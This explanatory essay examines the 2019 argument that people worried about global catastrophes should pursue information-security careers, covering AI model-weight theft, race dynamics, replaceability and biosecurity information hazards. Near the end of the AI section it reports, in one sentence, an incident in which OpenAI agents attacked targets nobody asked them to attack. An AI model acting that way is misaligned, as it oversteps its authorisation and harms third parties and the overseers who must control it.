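# The early effective-altruist case for information security careers

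## Effective altruist career advice and the state of AI security in 2019

In June 2019, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published the essay *Information security careers for global catastrophic risk reduction* on an online forum for effective altruists. They argued that some people who want to prevent global catastrophes should pursue careers in information security, because AI developers and biosecurity researchers would need security experts and would struggle to hire them. The careers charity 80,000 Hours helped spread the idea that year, and in 2023 it made information security one of its top recommendations.

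A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale, such as an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by advanced AI. Existential risks are the narrower set that threaten human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The 2019 essay concerns the wider category. It is short and hedged, and was written for readers who already shared a way of comparing careers and a view of where AI was heading.

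### The movement, the funder and the careers charity

Effective altruism is a social movement, and a loose body of ideas, about using evidence and argument to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many outsiders first met it through mosquito nets, a cheap and well-measured way to save lives, and through "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. A second strand dealt with dangers from new technology, where nobody can count the lives saved. In *Christine Peterson on the ’80s futurist movement* (Wiblin, 2017), Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, said effective altruism had relied too much on measurement. Robert Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, called that a fair criticism and added that people in the movement had discussed technological risks from the early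 days, but newcomers heard about mosquito nets first because they were easiest to explain.

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has funded work on AI safety since 2015. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent in June 2017. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, and by then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

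80,000 Hours is named for the approximate number of hours in a working life. Its staff told the Foresight Institute that they had been trying since 2011 "to figure out how best to choose a career with high social impact". The organisation publishes career research, offers free individual advice and produces a long-form interview podcast.

### How effective altruists compare careers

Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving choose causes by three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to it, and tractability is how much further progress extra resources would buy. Effective altruists often multiply the three together, and for careers the product looks like this:

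good done per extra worker = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in workers) × (percentage increase in workers ÷ extra worker)

The intermediate quantities cancel, leaving the amount of good one more person would do in the field. The first bracket is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. Neglectedness can greatly affect the result. One recruit enlarges a field of 20 people by 5 per cent, but a field of 20,000 by only 0.005 per cent. If the two fields are equally important and tractable, the recruit does a thousand times less good in the larger one.

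Whether information security is neglected depends on which jobs are counted. The profession as a whole is large and well paid, but in 2019 only a handful of people worked in GCR-focused roles, meaning security jobs whose main purpose or effect is to reduce global catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving's definition of neglectedness refers to *philanthropic* resources, so a field with plenty of commercial money can still qualify.

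Effective altruists use those criteria to rank problems. To rank jobs for a particular person, they also consider personal fit (how well that person would do the work compared with others who might do it) and replaceability (who would do it otherwise). On this view, a worker's impact is the difference between what she achieves and what her replacement would have achieved.

In a hypothetical example, an AI developer has one vacancy on its security team. Ana would prevent 100 points of harm per year in the job. If she turns it down, the developer hires Ben, who would prevent 90, so Ana's impact is 10 points. But if Ben is a good corporate engineer who has only ever prepared for ordinary criminals and doesn't consider foreign intelligence services, he would prevent only 40, and Ana's impact is 60. If there is no other candidate and the post would stay empty for a year, her impact in that year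 is the full 100.

If Ana could add 30 points a year in a different career, she should refuse the job in the first case and accept it in the other two. Her impact from taking the job also includes whatever Ben adds by working somewhere else, but this is hard to estimate and people usually leave it out.

Zabel and Muehlhauser relied on this reasoning explicitly. They wrote that a member of an AI project's security team could do a lot of good "if they are better than their replacement" or understand the AI safety problem better than the replacement would. If a rich AI company can hire excellent engineers on the open market, Ana is close to the 10-point case, and the career advice loses most of its force, however serious the danger. None of these quantities came from data, so the case for security careers was a qualitative judgement. Coefficient Giving's staff also rely on qualitative comparison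 for goals such as lowering the chance of a catastrophe, where the organisation concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual grants is "less illuminating".

### What security workers do, and what a model thief would take

Information security, or infosec, means preventing unauthorised people or programs from reading, altering or disrupting information and the systems that hold it. Textbooks call its three goals confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (they cannot change it) and availability (the system keeps working). Protecting files from theft (confidentiality) and stopping hackers from switching off a power grid (availability) call for rather different defences.

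The work usually starts with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what means, by which routes and for which assets. For an AI developer, the asset might be a trained model, the attackers might be a rival firm, a criminal gang or a state, and the routes might include a deceived employee, a bribed one or a badly configured server. Security staff then decide which defences are worth their cost, install and maintain them, and audit them to see whether they work. The job suits people with what practitioners call the security mindset. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, explained it to Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Bruce Schneier on how insecure electronic voting could break the United States*, using the example of a toy ant farm whose buyer fills in a card and receives a tube of live ants by post. Most people think this is neat, but a hacker notices that the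 company will send ants to anyone whose address is on the card.

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, and a trained network consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, which its developer owns. During training, a computer feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its output is, adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times on many specialised chips. Training is expensive because of this repetition and the failed attempts along the way. Once the numbers are settled, a fairly short program can run the model, and copying it means copying a file.

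GPT-2, the text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, had about 1.5 billion weights in its largest version. At four bytes each, they fill about 6 gigabytes, which an ordinary 100-megabit connection can transfer in eight minutes. Introducing a later interview with Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at the AI company Anthropic, 80,000 Hours said that training a leading model could cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, yet the result might be only a few gigabytes and run on a laptop. The biggest models were larger than that. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 successor to GPT-2, had 175 billion weights, or about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which was too large to run on an ordinary laptop but small enough for a thief to carry away on one portable drive.

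A thief who has a model's weights can run the model and train it further for purposes the developer forbade. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed a research group on AI governance at Oxford, pointed out in *AI Governance* (2018) that if training takes a great deal of computing power and running the trained model takes little, the machines used for training could afterwards run thousands of copies. Stealing the weights does not provide those machines, however, or the staff who could build the next model, so a thief with few chips gets much less from the weights than a state with many.

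### Little to steal, so far

In 2019 most of what AI laboratories knew was publicly available. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, judged in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) that most leading developers worked with "a high but not maximal degree of openness". Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu presented their latest results at conferences and posted them online, sometimes with the source code. People also carried ideas between firms when they changed jobs. Laboratories allowed publication partly out of self-interest, because able young researchers wanted to build a reputation and would have been hard to recruit otherwise. In August 2018 Dafoe likewise described basic research as open and said that companies' private work tended to consist of applying known techniques.

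OpenAI said in its April 2018 Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in the future. In February 2019 it released only a small version of GPT-2, citing the danger that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full weights in November, making GPT-2 what is now called an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

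OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model because it was worried about misuse. But it had described its method, and in August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, trained and released a model of the same size while OpenAI was still withholding its own. Competent outsiders could reproduce a frontier model from published papers and borrowed computing power, which was more direct than stealing one.

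Zabel and Muehlhauser's essay appeared in the middle of that staged release. An argument for security careers based on the risk of AI theft was therefore a forecast. It depended on developers no longer publishing their best work, and on models becoming both too expensive for outsiders to reproduce and valuable enough to attract capable attackers. Anyone who looked only at the laboratories of 2019 could reasonably have found the worry premature.

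### Where the idea came from

Bostrom's report contains most of the strategic reasoning, although he applied it to the question of what would happen if AI developers chose to share more. His answer about the long run depended on two problems. The control problem is how to design an AI system that does what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good. He reasoned that if everybody has the same algorithms and source code, competitors differ mainly in computing power and data. More groups are then close to the frontier, and the race to build the most advanced AI becomes tighter.

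In a tight race, a developer cannot pause for safety work without risking its lead. Bostrom imagined a developer that needs six more months to design, implement and test a control method after the rest of the system is finished. It can take that time if it has a long lead, but if rivals are close behind, it may lose the lead to someone less careful. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. Competition also discourages safety methods that slow a system down. Bostrom did not conclude that secrecy is best. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI, he thought the near-term effects of sharing were mostly good, and he favoured openness about safety techniques and goals. In *Clopen AI*, published the same year (2016), the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna reported that people in her field disagreed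 on the question and discussed which parts of research to open and which to close.

Theft, like openness, gives others access to a developer's work, so Bostrom's worry about races applies to it too. In one respect it applies more strongly, because the openness he analysed covered code, algorithms and ideas, and a poorer rival who had these would still be short of computing power and data. Trained weights already contain the results of both, so a thief who takes them skips the most expensive step. Theft is less likely to bring the main benefit of openness, because a stolen model goes to whoever was able and willing to steal it, and the public gets access only if the thief publishes it.

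Two years later Dafoe came closer to making a recommendation. He wrote that if an AI race is likely, and if a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, then it would "arguably be preferable" for leaders to stop their capabilities from diffusing to others. He also included "insecure compute" in a list of factors whose effect on races he thought needed study. He did not elaborate on that item there, and his agenda contains questions for researchers but no advice about becoming a security engineer. The agenda does share some terms with the 2019 essay. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, a definition Dafoe took from Open Philanthropy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason broadly across domains.

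The borrowing reflects how small the circle was. Dafoe thanked Muehlhauser among the people who had helped most with the agenda, and the Open Philanthropy Project helped fund Dafoe's group, GovAI. Zabel and Muehlhauser were probably right when they wrote in 2019 that their view of AI theft was common among people who had studied such questions for several years. But many of those people had read one another's drafts, and some shared a funder, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

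Concern about civilisation's dependence on badly secured computers led more directly to the career advice. In the interview published in October 2017, Wiblin asked Peterson whether more people should specialise in computer security, and she said yes. She thought software would soon be able to probe other software for flaws automatically, perhaps with the AI available in two or three years, and that whoever had it could take down the systems that deliver food, water and electricity. She called this "a huge catastrophic risk" but did not call it existential. She thought patching would not be enough because the common operating systems were fundamentally insecure. She wanted the world to move to systems built for security from the start, such as seL4, a small operating-system core that its developers had mathematically proved correct. She relayed a proposal to force this move, in which the US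 National Security Agency would announce a ten-year deadline, after which it would publish every software vulnerability it had been hoarding.

Peterson was worried about availability across the whole of society, and her answer did not involve stolen AI models. She also explicitly set AGI aside, so her answer did not depend on any assumption about it. Earlier in the same conversation, she had described a workshop where AI organisations discussed the chance that AGI might arrive in under ten years, and she had urged strategies that are "robust across a variety of time frames". This kind of robustness, where an action looks good under many different views of how AI will develop, later became a selling point for security work.

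Wiblin told Peterson that the topic was fairly new to him. When he asked what a listener should study and where to find a job, Peterson, who is not a programmer, referred him to a paper she had written with two colleagues, one of whom worked on computer security at Google.

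## The argument from AI theft

Peterson wanted security specialists to repair the computers that the whole of society depends on. Twenty months later, Zabel and Muehlhauser gave a narrower reason for entering the field: AI developers would need protection from thieves. Their case takes up three short paragraphs and a footnote, and they left some of its steps unstated. With those filled in, it runs like this:

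1. As AI improves, the leading AI projects will probably face more and more sophisticated and well-funded attacks, by states among others, that aim to steal their technology.
2. Some of these attacks will succeed unless teams of highly skilled security professionals stop them.
3. Theft raises the odds that a malicious or careless group is the first to deploy transformative AI.
4. Theft also makes races between AI developers fiercer and less stable, so that someone may deploy in haste, with too little time for testing and for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their designers intend).
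5. A member of such a security team does a lot of good if she is better than her replacement, or understands AI risk better.
6. Some people who already care about global catastrophic risks could train to become such a member.

So some of these people should consider careers in information security. This conclusion depends on premises 1, 2, 5 and 6, and on at least one of premises 3 and 4, since either is enough to make theft a possible cause of catastrophe.

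### Can defenders stop a state?

Premise 1 is an empirical forecast. Zabel and Muehlhauser cited no attack on an AI laboratory and named no state that was planning one. They reasoned that as AI improves, it becomes more worth stealing and will attract more capable thieves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly argues that closed models attract everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states because they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. It reports no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

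The 2019 essay refers to "AI-related intellectual property" and never mentions model weights. The term also covers source code, training methods and unpublished ideas. This broader scope makes premise 1 easier to satisfy, because copying a training method counts as theft. But it weakens premise 3, because a training method saves the thief much less work and money than a finished model.

Premise 2 has a gap. Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote that bad outcomes seem likely if skilled teams do not mitigate the attacks. It doesn't follow that skilled teams would prevent those outcomes, which the career advice also assumes. Suppose a determined state would succeed 95 times in 100 against an ordinary security team and 90 times in 100 against an excellent one. Their claim would still be true, but the excellent team would make very little difference. If the excellent team cut the figure to 30, the case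 for joining it would be strong. Zabel and Muehlhauser did not say which scenario is closer to the truth.

A defence can be useful without making theft impossible, however. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in November 2017, he graded the security that a responsible AGI project would need. At the lowest grade, random people cannot wander through the building. At the grade he called adequate, a major government cannot take the technology silently without making an unusual effort. For that grade he wanted background checks like those for a government security clearance, computers disconnected from outside networks, and guards in the server room. He also wanted to stop leaks of any information that would let outsiders rebuild the code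 within about a year, so he valued delay too.

### Is the thief worse than the victim?

Premise 3 compares the thieves with the developer they robbed, because theft does harm in this way only if the thieves are more reckless or more malicious. There is a decent reason to expect that they would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that now encourage leading companies to deploy their models safely. However, a state agency might handle a stolen system carefully, because it would also suffer if it lost control of the system.

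The comparison can also fail because the developer is no good. Yudkowsky complained in 2017 that "there is no good guy group in AGI", and he judged that both OpenAI and DeepMind fell far short of what was needed, but he still wanted strong security. He expected that a project would need at least a year in which its system was powerful but not yet safe to use, and that anyone who had the code during that year could remove the safeguards and destroy the world. He thought that if several governments had it, at least one would get safety wrong, and that "each of them will fear the others". On this view, the number of groups that hold the code matters much more than their motives.

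Someone who trusts the leading laboratories no more than the thieves can therefore drop premise 3 and keep premise 4. But that person might also doubt whether working for a leading laboratory does much good. Zabel and Muehlhauser assumed without argument that the leading projects are worth protecting.

### The footnote on lead time

Bostrom had warned that a developer with rivals close behind cannot use safety methods that cause delay without risking its lead. In a footnote to premise 4, Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote that even when a developer has no close rivals and no fear of being "scooped", its leaders will probably spend more on thorough safety testing if they trust that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime.

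In a hypothetical example, a developer has finished a powerful system twelve months ahead of anyone else, and thorough checks would take six months. Without theft, it can complete them and still be six months ahead. If its leaders believe there is a fixed chance *p* of theft each month, the chance that a thief gets the system before *n* months of checks are over is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10 per cent, six months of checks carry a 47 per cent chance of theft and two months carry 19 per cent. The leaders will then be tempted to stop after two, because launching early lets the developer use its lead before losing it, even though the system is no harder to steal. If *p* is 1 per cent, the full six months carry a risk of only 6 per cent.

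The footnote is about how secure leaders believe their system is, which can differ from its actual security. Leaders who fear theft will hurry even if the system is well protected, while leaders who feel safe will run all their checks even if the system is badly protected and may be stolen before they finish. The benefit depends on security staff both protecting the system and giving management an honest and convincing estimate of how well protected it is. It also depends on leaders spending the extra time on safety, when they could use it to add features.

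The mechanism also assumes that leaders care strongly about being first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the reasoning of people who favour racing as a two-player table. A player who races alone gets 4, two players who both hold back get 3 each, two who both race get 2 each, and one who holds back alone gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that nobody raced. A developer with a long and secure lead can avoid this problem, because it can hold back for a while and still arrive first. If someone steals its system, it faces the problem again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the table, partly because they doubt that the first developer of AGI could dominate everyone else. If laboratory leaders came to agree with them, they would have less reason to rush,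 and theft would do less to speed up the race.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people who are ahead behave more safely. Pairs of volunteers played a simplified AI race. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

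The data did not support the preregistered hypotheses about the size of the risk and the players' attitudes to risk. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, those who were further ahead chose the unsafe option less often when both sides had played safe in the previous round. That effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and it did not hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves. The opponent's last move was a better predictor, since players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. These results only weakly support the footnote. Nobody in the game could steal anything, and volunteers playing for small stakes may not behave like company executives.

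### Other ways to lose a lead, and the cost of secrecy

Theft is only one way a leader loses ground. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow the leaders so closely. Their methods include distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), reading about promising techniques, copying efficiency gains that others have proven, hearing gossip, and using spies to steal secrets or weights. A perfect defence against theft would therefore preserve some of the roughly seven months of lead that American laboratories lose in these ways, but nobody has shown how much.

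Security can also make a race worse if it leaves rivals unsure how capable a developer is. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that an actor who overestimates a rival's capability may invest too much in its own, which raises the risk for everybody. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Fudenberg and Koh, who modelled two firms choosing how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. They found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. I expect protecting weights to cause less of this problem than hiding progress. A developer can publish its test results while guarding the model, although its rivals would have to believe the results.

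A pause by the leader doesn't give the follower a reason to pause either. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the New Indian Express, describes a model of a two-player race in which the leader can pause while the follower sprints. According to the columnist, this situation ends in the model when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply is cut. Better security would presumably have the same limitation. It gives the leader more time, but what happens after that depends on what the follower wants.

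The view that time and theft are linked has since become mainstream in the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He wanted to gain this time without giving up the American lead, so he paired the slowdown with safeguards against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping both.

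### What "a common view" can support

To support premises 1 to 4, Zabel and Muehlhauser relied on their report that, "as far as we know", the view was common among specialists. They added that these specialists still disagreed a good deal about the details and about which risks were larger. They did not derive the premises from data or a model.

Yudkowsky's document is evidence that the report was accurate. Well before the essay, he had asked for protection against state theft and a lead of at least a year over less cautious projects, and he had connected the two. But he wrote the document as an informal answer to an AI researcher, and MIRI released it only later, so a sceptical reader of the essay in 2019 could not have checked it. Staff at MIRI, Bostrom's institute, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy itself were among those who commented on the essay before publication. They were well placed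 to spot errors of strategy, but most of them already thought transformative AI was worth planning for, so a reader who doubted that would learn little from their agreement.

Agreement among specialists is reasonable evidence for premises 3 and 4, because no one can test them by experiment and judgments about them rest mostly on careful thinking. It is weaker evidence for premises 1 and 2, which concern what foreign intelligence services want and what defenders can stop. Those questions are better judged by people with experience of attacks by such services, and few AI strategists had that experience.

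### Better than the replacement

Premise 5 is close to a tautology, because someone who is better than her replacement will do more good. The conclusion therefore depends on premise 6, that the people the essay addressed would be better than their replacements.

A career changer would find it hard to offer more skill than the experienced people a rich laboratory can hire, since just matching them would take years. A better understanding of AI risk is a more promising advantage for someone who has, in Zabel and Muehlhauser's words, "spent many years thinking about AI" with catastrophic risks in mind. They suggested that such a person might focus more on defending against states and on the issues that matter most for alignment. They also thought this person might be better at forecasting, at explicit cost-effectiveness estimates and at adjusting for the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for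 a risky step to go ahead when any one optimist in a group can take it alone.

How much this helps depends on the work. The essay mostly has security experts do standard work on threat models, defences and audits, which a good engineer with no interest in AI risk could do equally well. They would also assess how much risk reduction is feasible, so that a project can decide which lines of research to pursue. In that role, a security expert can tell a laboratory not to build something it cannot protect, which an ordinary contractor is less likely to volunteer.

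In the comments under the essay, one of its two authors described the main role they had in mind as something close to a "security officer". This person would think through unusual threat models, plausibly including targeted attacks by states, and develop partly custom systems to address them. She would then ask users about the trade-off between convenience and security, and train them. Inventing new cryptography might sometimes be useful but was not the typical job. The author also said that Open Philanthropy had struggled to find experienced experts who readily adapted standard security thinking to its concerns. This supports the idea that understanding is scarcer than skill, but the evidence comes from a funder seeking help for itself and its grantees. An AI company offers a more conventional job and may have less trouble hiring.

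Even if understanding of security is scarce, there may be other ways to supply it than retraining altruists as engineers. One commenter, who had done a little security work and once tried to hire a security officer, suspected that people who are good at security have a way of thinking that a career path does not easily produce. The commenter therefore thought it might be worth persuading people already far along in the field to care about catastrophic risks, but also reported that many security people they knew thought effective altruists were wrong about those risks. If experts are hard to persuade, training people who already agree looks more worthwhile.

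### Influence from inside the laboratory

Zabel and Muehlhauser claimed a second benefit, mostly unrelated to theft. They thought someone on the security team might also be able to improve the laboratory's behavior in other ways, for example by creating "additional demand and capacity" for addressing accident risks (harm that nobody intended) as well as misuse risks (deliberate harm using an AI system). So the security engineer would be one more person who asks for safety testing and can help do it.

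They gave no example of this happening. A junior engineer who looks after servers may have no say over how the company trains its models, and a large laboratory may have separate safety staff who don't welcome advice. But the claim is stronger when replaceability is considered. In the earlier example, Ben might run the servers as competently as Ana, but he would never ask for an alignment test, so almost all of Ana's influence on that subject would be additional. This claim has the least evidence of any in the argument, but it is also the one where a motivated recruit differs most from her replacement.

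In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described another way staff affect laboratories. He wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he claimed, the other companies become much more interested in that practice "almost without fail". He gave no figures, and he was describing the success of his own strategy. If he is right, a sought-after security expert could have some influence on a laboratory by refusing to work there and explaining why.

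### How much they claimed

The numbered conclusion above is a bit stronger than what Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote. They thought security was "worth further exploring" as a career path, and they hoped that people who might fit would seriously consider it if further investigation bore out their reasoning. They drew on their own experience as grantmakers and were not stating an official position of Open Philanthropy. They said they had not looked much into how best to pursue the path, and one of them noted in the comments that 80,000 Hours typically studied a career in more depth. They expected the training to be very challenging, mainly for technical reasons, and did not know how many of those who tried would succeed. For these reasons they were "especially wary of making strong recommendations". They suggested switching to security only to people who could accept the risk of not finding a directly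 relevant job within a couple of years.

Premises 1 to 4 only have to be plausible to support this modest conclusion, because a person with the right background loses little by trying if the fallback is a well-paid job in a growing profession. At least one reader commented below the essay that it had led them to apply for a six-month internal rotation at Google as a security engineer, starting the following Tuesday.

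The essay lacks several arguments that people now associate with this career path. For example, Zabel and Muehlhauser did not claim that security work is robust across different views of AI's future. A reader could infer something like it from the other uses they listed for the same skills, in biosecurity and research, and from the fallback salary. But the theft argument alone is not very robust, because it assumes that transformative AI is coming, that a few projects will lead, and that the world is safer if nobody steals from them.

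The 2019 essay is about keeping human thieves out and does not consider the AI system itself as an attacker. By September 2026, Amodei was citing an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

They treated government mainly as a place to train. They recommended joining a top industry team, such as Google's, "or maybe" taking a relevant role at an agency like the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ. When a commenter doubted that junior government posts would offer enough flexibility or good mentoring, one of them replied that this was roughly why they had written "maybe", and added that a strong security clearance might give someone access to classified knowledge about repelling state hackers. They did not discuss whether governments should set security standards for AI laboratories or defend them directly. Yudkowsky had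 raised the second possibility. He rated military-level protection as excellent, but found it hard to see how seeking it could avoid being counterproductive, because he doubted that any organisation able to provide such force could be trusted to control the project.

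## The argument from biological risk and the dispute over secrecy

The biological part of Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 essay is only four short paragraphs long. AI developers need protection from thieves because they are building something powerful, but this part of the essay is about people who are trying to prevent an engineered pandemic and whose notes could help somebody cause one.

The 2019 essay gives the example of a researcher who studies how to develop countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against different types of pathogen. She records the weak points in existing defences so that others can repair them, but anyone who obtains her notes also learns where to attack. Such notes pose an information hazard, which Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

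Zabel and Muehlhauser thought states might want such files more than anyone else did. They had the impression that many national security specialists in biosecurity believe some states already run bioweapons programmes, and they worried that these programmes would expand as biotechnology made weapons cheaper or more sophisticated. States are also the most likely source of sophisticated cyberattacks, so the two expected security work in this area to be "very important but potentially very challenging". Their evidence for the programmes was public statements, including a White House briefing of September 2018, and private conversations that a reader cannot check.

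They also wrote that, even without any theft, fear of leaks was already hampering Open Philanthropy and its grantees in studying important aspects of biological risk. Better security would let these groups investigate questions they had been avoiding, provided they believed the security worked, as in the footnote on lead time.

### Who would gain from the file?

The essay does not discuss a weakness in this argument. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) pointed out that highly sophisticated bad actors probably already know the hazards that are easy to discover, or can find them without help. A state with an established weapons programme and skilled hackers could therefore steal a think tank's notes and learn little. A small terrorist group might learn a great deal from the same notes, but it is much less able to steal them.

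Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, used "Goldilocks zone" for the dangerous middle range of attackers, who can apply a piece of knowledge but not discover it. A state just starting a weapons programme might be in this zone, especially if it already has competent hackers.

Poor defences could also let mediocre hackers, and not only states, steal hazardous biological information. FCW's *Will hackers find bioweapon secrets in the cloud?* (2014) reported on a science policy event where panellists worried that hackers could take such information from research computers, helped by the lax security of many academic institutions.

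Stolen notes are also less useful than stolen model weights, because someone with a biological design still needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn in the lab and rarely write down.

### Desk research, laboratory work and DNA made to order

In a footnote, Zabel and Muehlhauser limited their argument to deskwork, such as reading, analysis and planning. They thought bench research on biological agents was substantially riskier overall. Doing it safely also takes expertise in biosafety, such as how to contain agents and handle samples, so a security expert could address much of the risk from deskwork but only part of the risk from laboratory work. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected recruits who cared about global catastrophes to work more with academics and think tanks than other security experts would.

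A commenter under the essay suggested a different target, and wanted people with security skills to protect DNA synthesis equipment and automated laboratories. Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them, and some screen each order against a list of dangerous sequences. The commenter worried that someone could get around these controls or hijack the synthesis equipment itself. The job would also require enough political skill to persuade companies and policymakers, and the commenter did not expect anyone to do it by default until something went wrong.

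This proposal is about integrity, whereas the essay's argument is about confidentiality. The defender has to stop an intruder from giving a machine harmful instructions, even if the intruder learns nothing secret. A field called cyberbiosecurity was forming around such problems, and *Mapping the Cyberbiosecurity Enterprise* (Murch and DiEuliis, 2019) collected articles on it, including one about how the biotech industry perceives the risk. Another commenter doubted that general security skills transfer so easily, arguing that a person could become good at securing web browsers and still have trouble applying those insights to biosecurity.

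### Schneier's objection

Wiblin put the biological argument to Schneier in the interview that Wiblin and Harris published in October 2019. He suggested that people who want to prevent misuse of synthetic biology should perhaps not write down the worst scenarios they can imagine, because somebody might steal the list.

Schneier rejected this completely. He used to run an annual contest on his blog for the scariest disaster plot involving computers, and readers asked him not to give terrorists ideas. He replied that ideas are "the easiest thing in the world to get" and that execution is hard. In his view, bad actors already have the ideas, so if everyone else keeps quiet, only the bad actors will be thinking about them. He also argued that secrecy delays others very little, because somebody almost as good in another laboratory will have the same idea within weeks.

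Security specialists dismissively call relying on an attacker's ignorance "security by obscurity", but their usual practice includes some secrecy. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first reports it privately, then publishes it after allowing time for repairs. Schneier said later in the interview that Google keeps its search-ranking algorithm secret, partly so that other companies cannot game it. He added that such secrets do not last and that security comes from moving fast.

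Wiblin asked about a world-class synthetic biologist, or someone in a government weapons programme, who has an idea that others lack and would be happy to delay them by five or ten years. Schneier guessed that the delay would be two to three weeks. When Wiblin asked whether biology might differ from computing, Schneier replied that people would wish it did, but he offered no evidence from biology.

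Whether secrecy helps depends largely on how long attackers would take to find a weakness by themselves. A weakness in the defences against some pathogen might take five years to repair if everyone knows about it, and seven if only a small trusted group does. Publishing immediately would give attackers five years to exploit it before the repair is ready. If the group works quietly and attackers find the weakness after three weeks, they have almost seven years, so publishing is better. If they take five years to find it, they have only two. On these figures, quiet work is better whenever attackers need more than two years to find the weakness.

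But if someone steals the group's notes after one year, attackers have six years to exploit the weakness, which is worse than if the finder had published at once. Working in secret therefore makes sense only with good security. So the case for hiring security staff in biosecurity depends partly on Wiblin being closer to right than Schneier about the delay.

The cases that Lewis and colleagues described give Schneier some support. In 2011, two prominent virologists both concluded, from different experiments, that a dangerous bird flu virus could become transmissible between mammals. Ten years earlier, Australian scientists had published an unexpected finding about a mouse virus that could kill vaccinated mice, and another group at the same institution said they could have predicted it. Leading laboratories evidently have the same ideas. But a group of amateurs might never have those ideas,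 and Lewis and colleagues warned that publicising even an easily rediscovered hazard can be risky when there are many unsophisticated attackers.

### Are ideas really that common?

Bostrom had given a partial answer eight years earlier by distinguishing data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough to guide a capable developer. Schneier's point that execution is hard does not make data hazards less serious, because if execution is the main obstacle, detailed data that makes it easier deserves the most protection.

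Bostrom also described attention hazards, where drawing attention to a known idea increases the risk. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker "faces a vast search task" in finding the best one. A well-researched list of society's worst vulnerabilities spares him much of that search, even if every item on it has already appeared in a science fiction story.

History suggests that public concern about a weapon can lead enemies to pursue it. According to Lewis and colleagues, the public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol inspired Japan's own programme, because Japan inferred that Western powers thought such weapons were useful. American concern about bioterrorism likewise prompted al-Qaeda to begin a programme.

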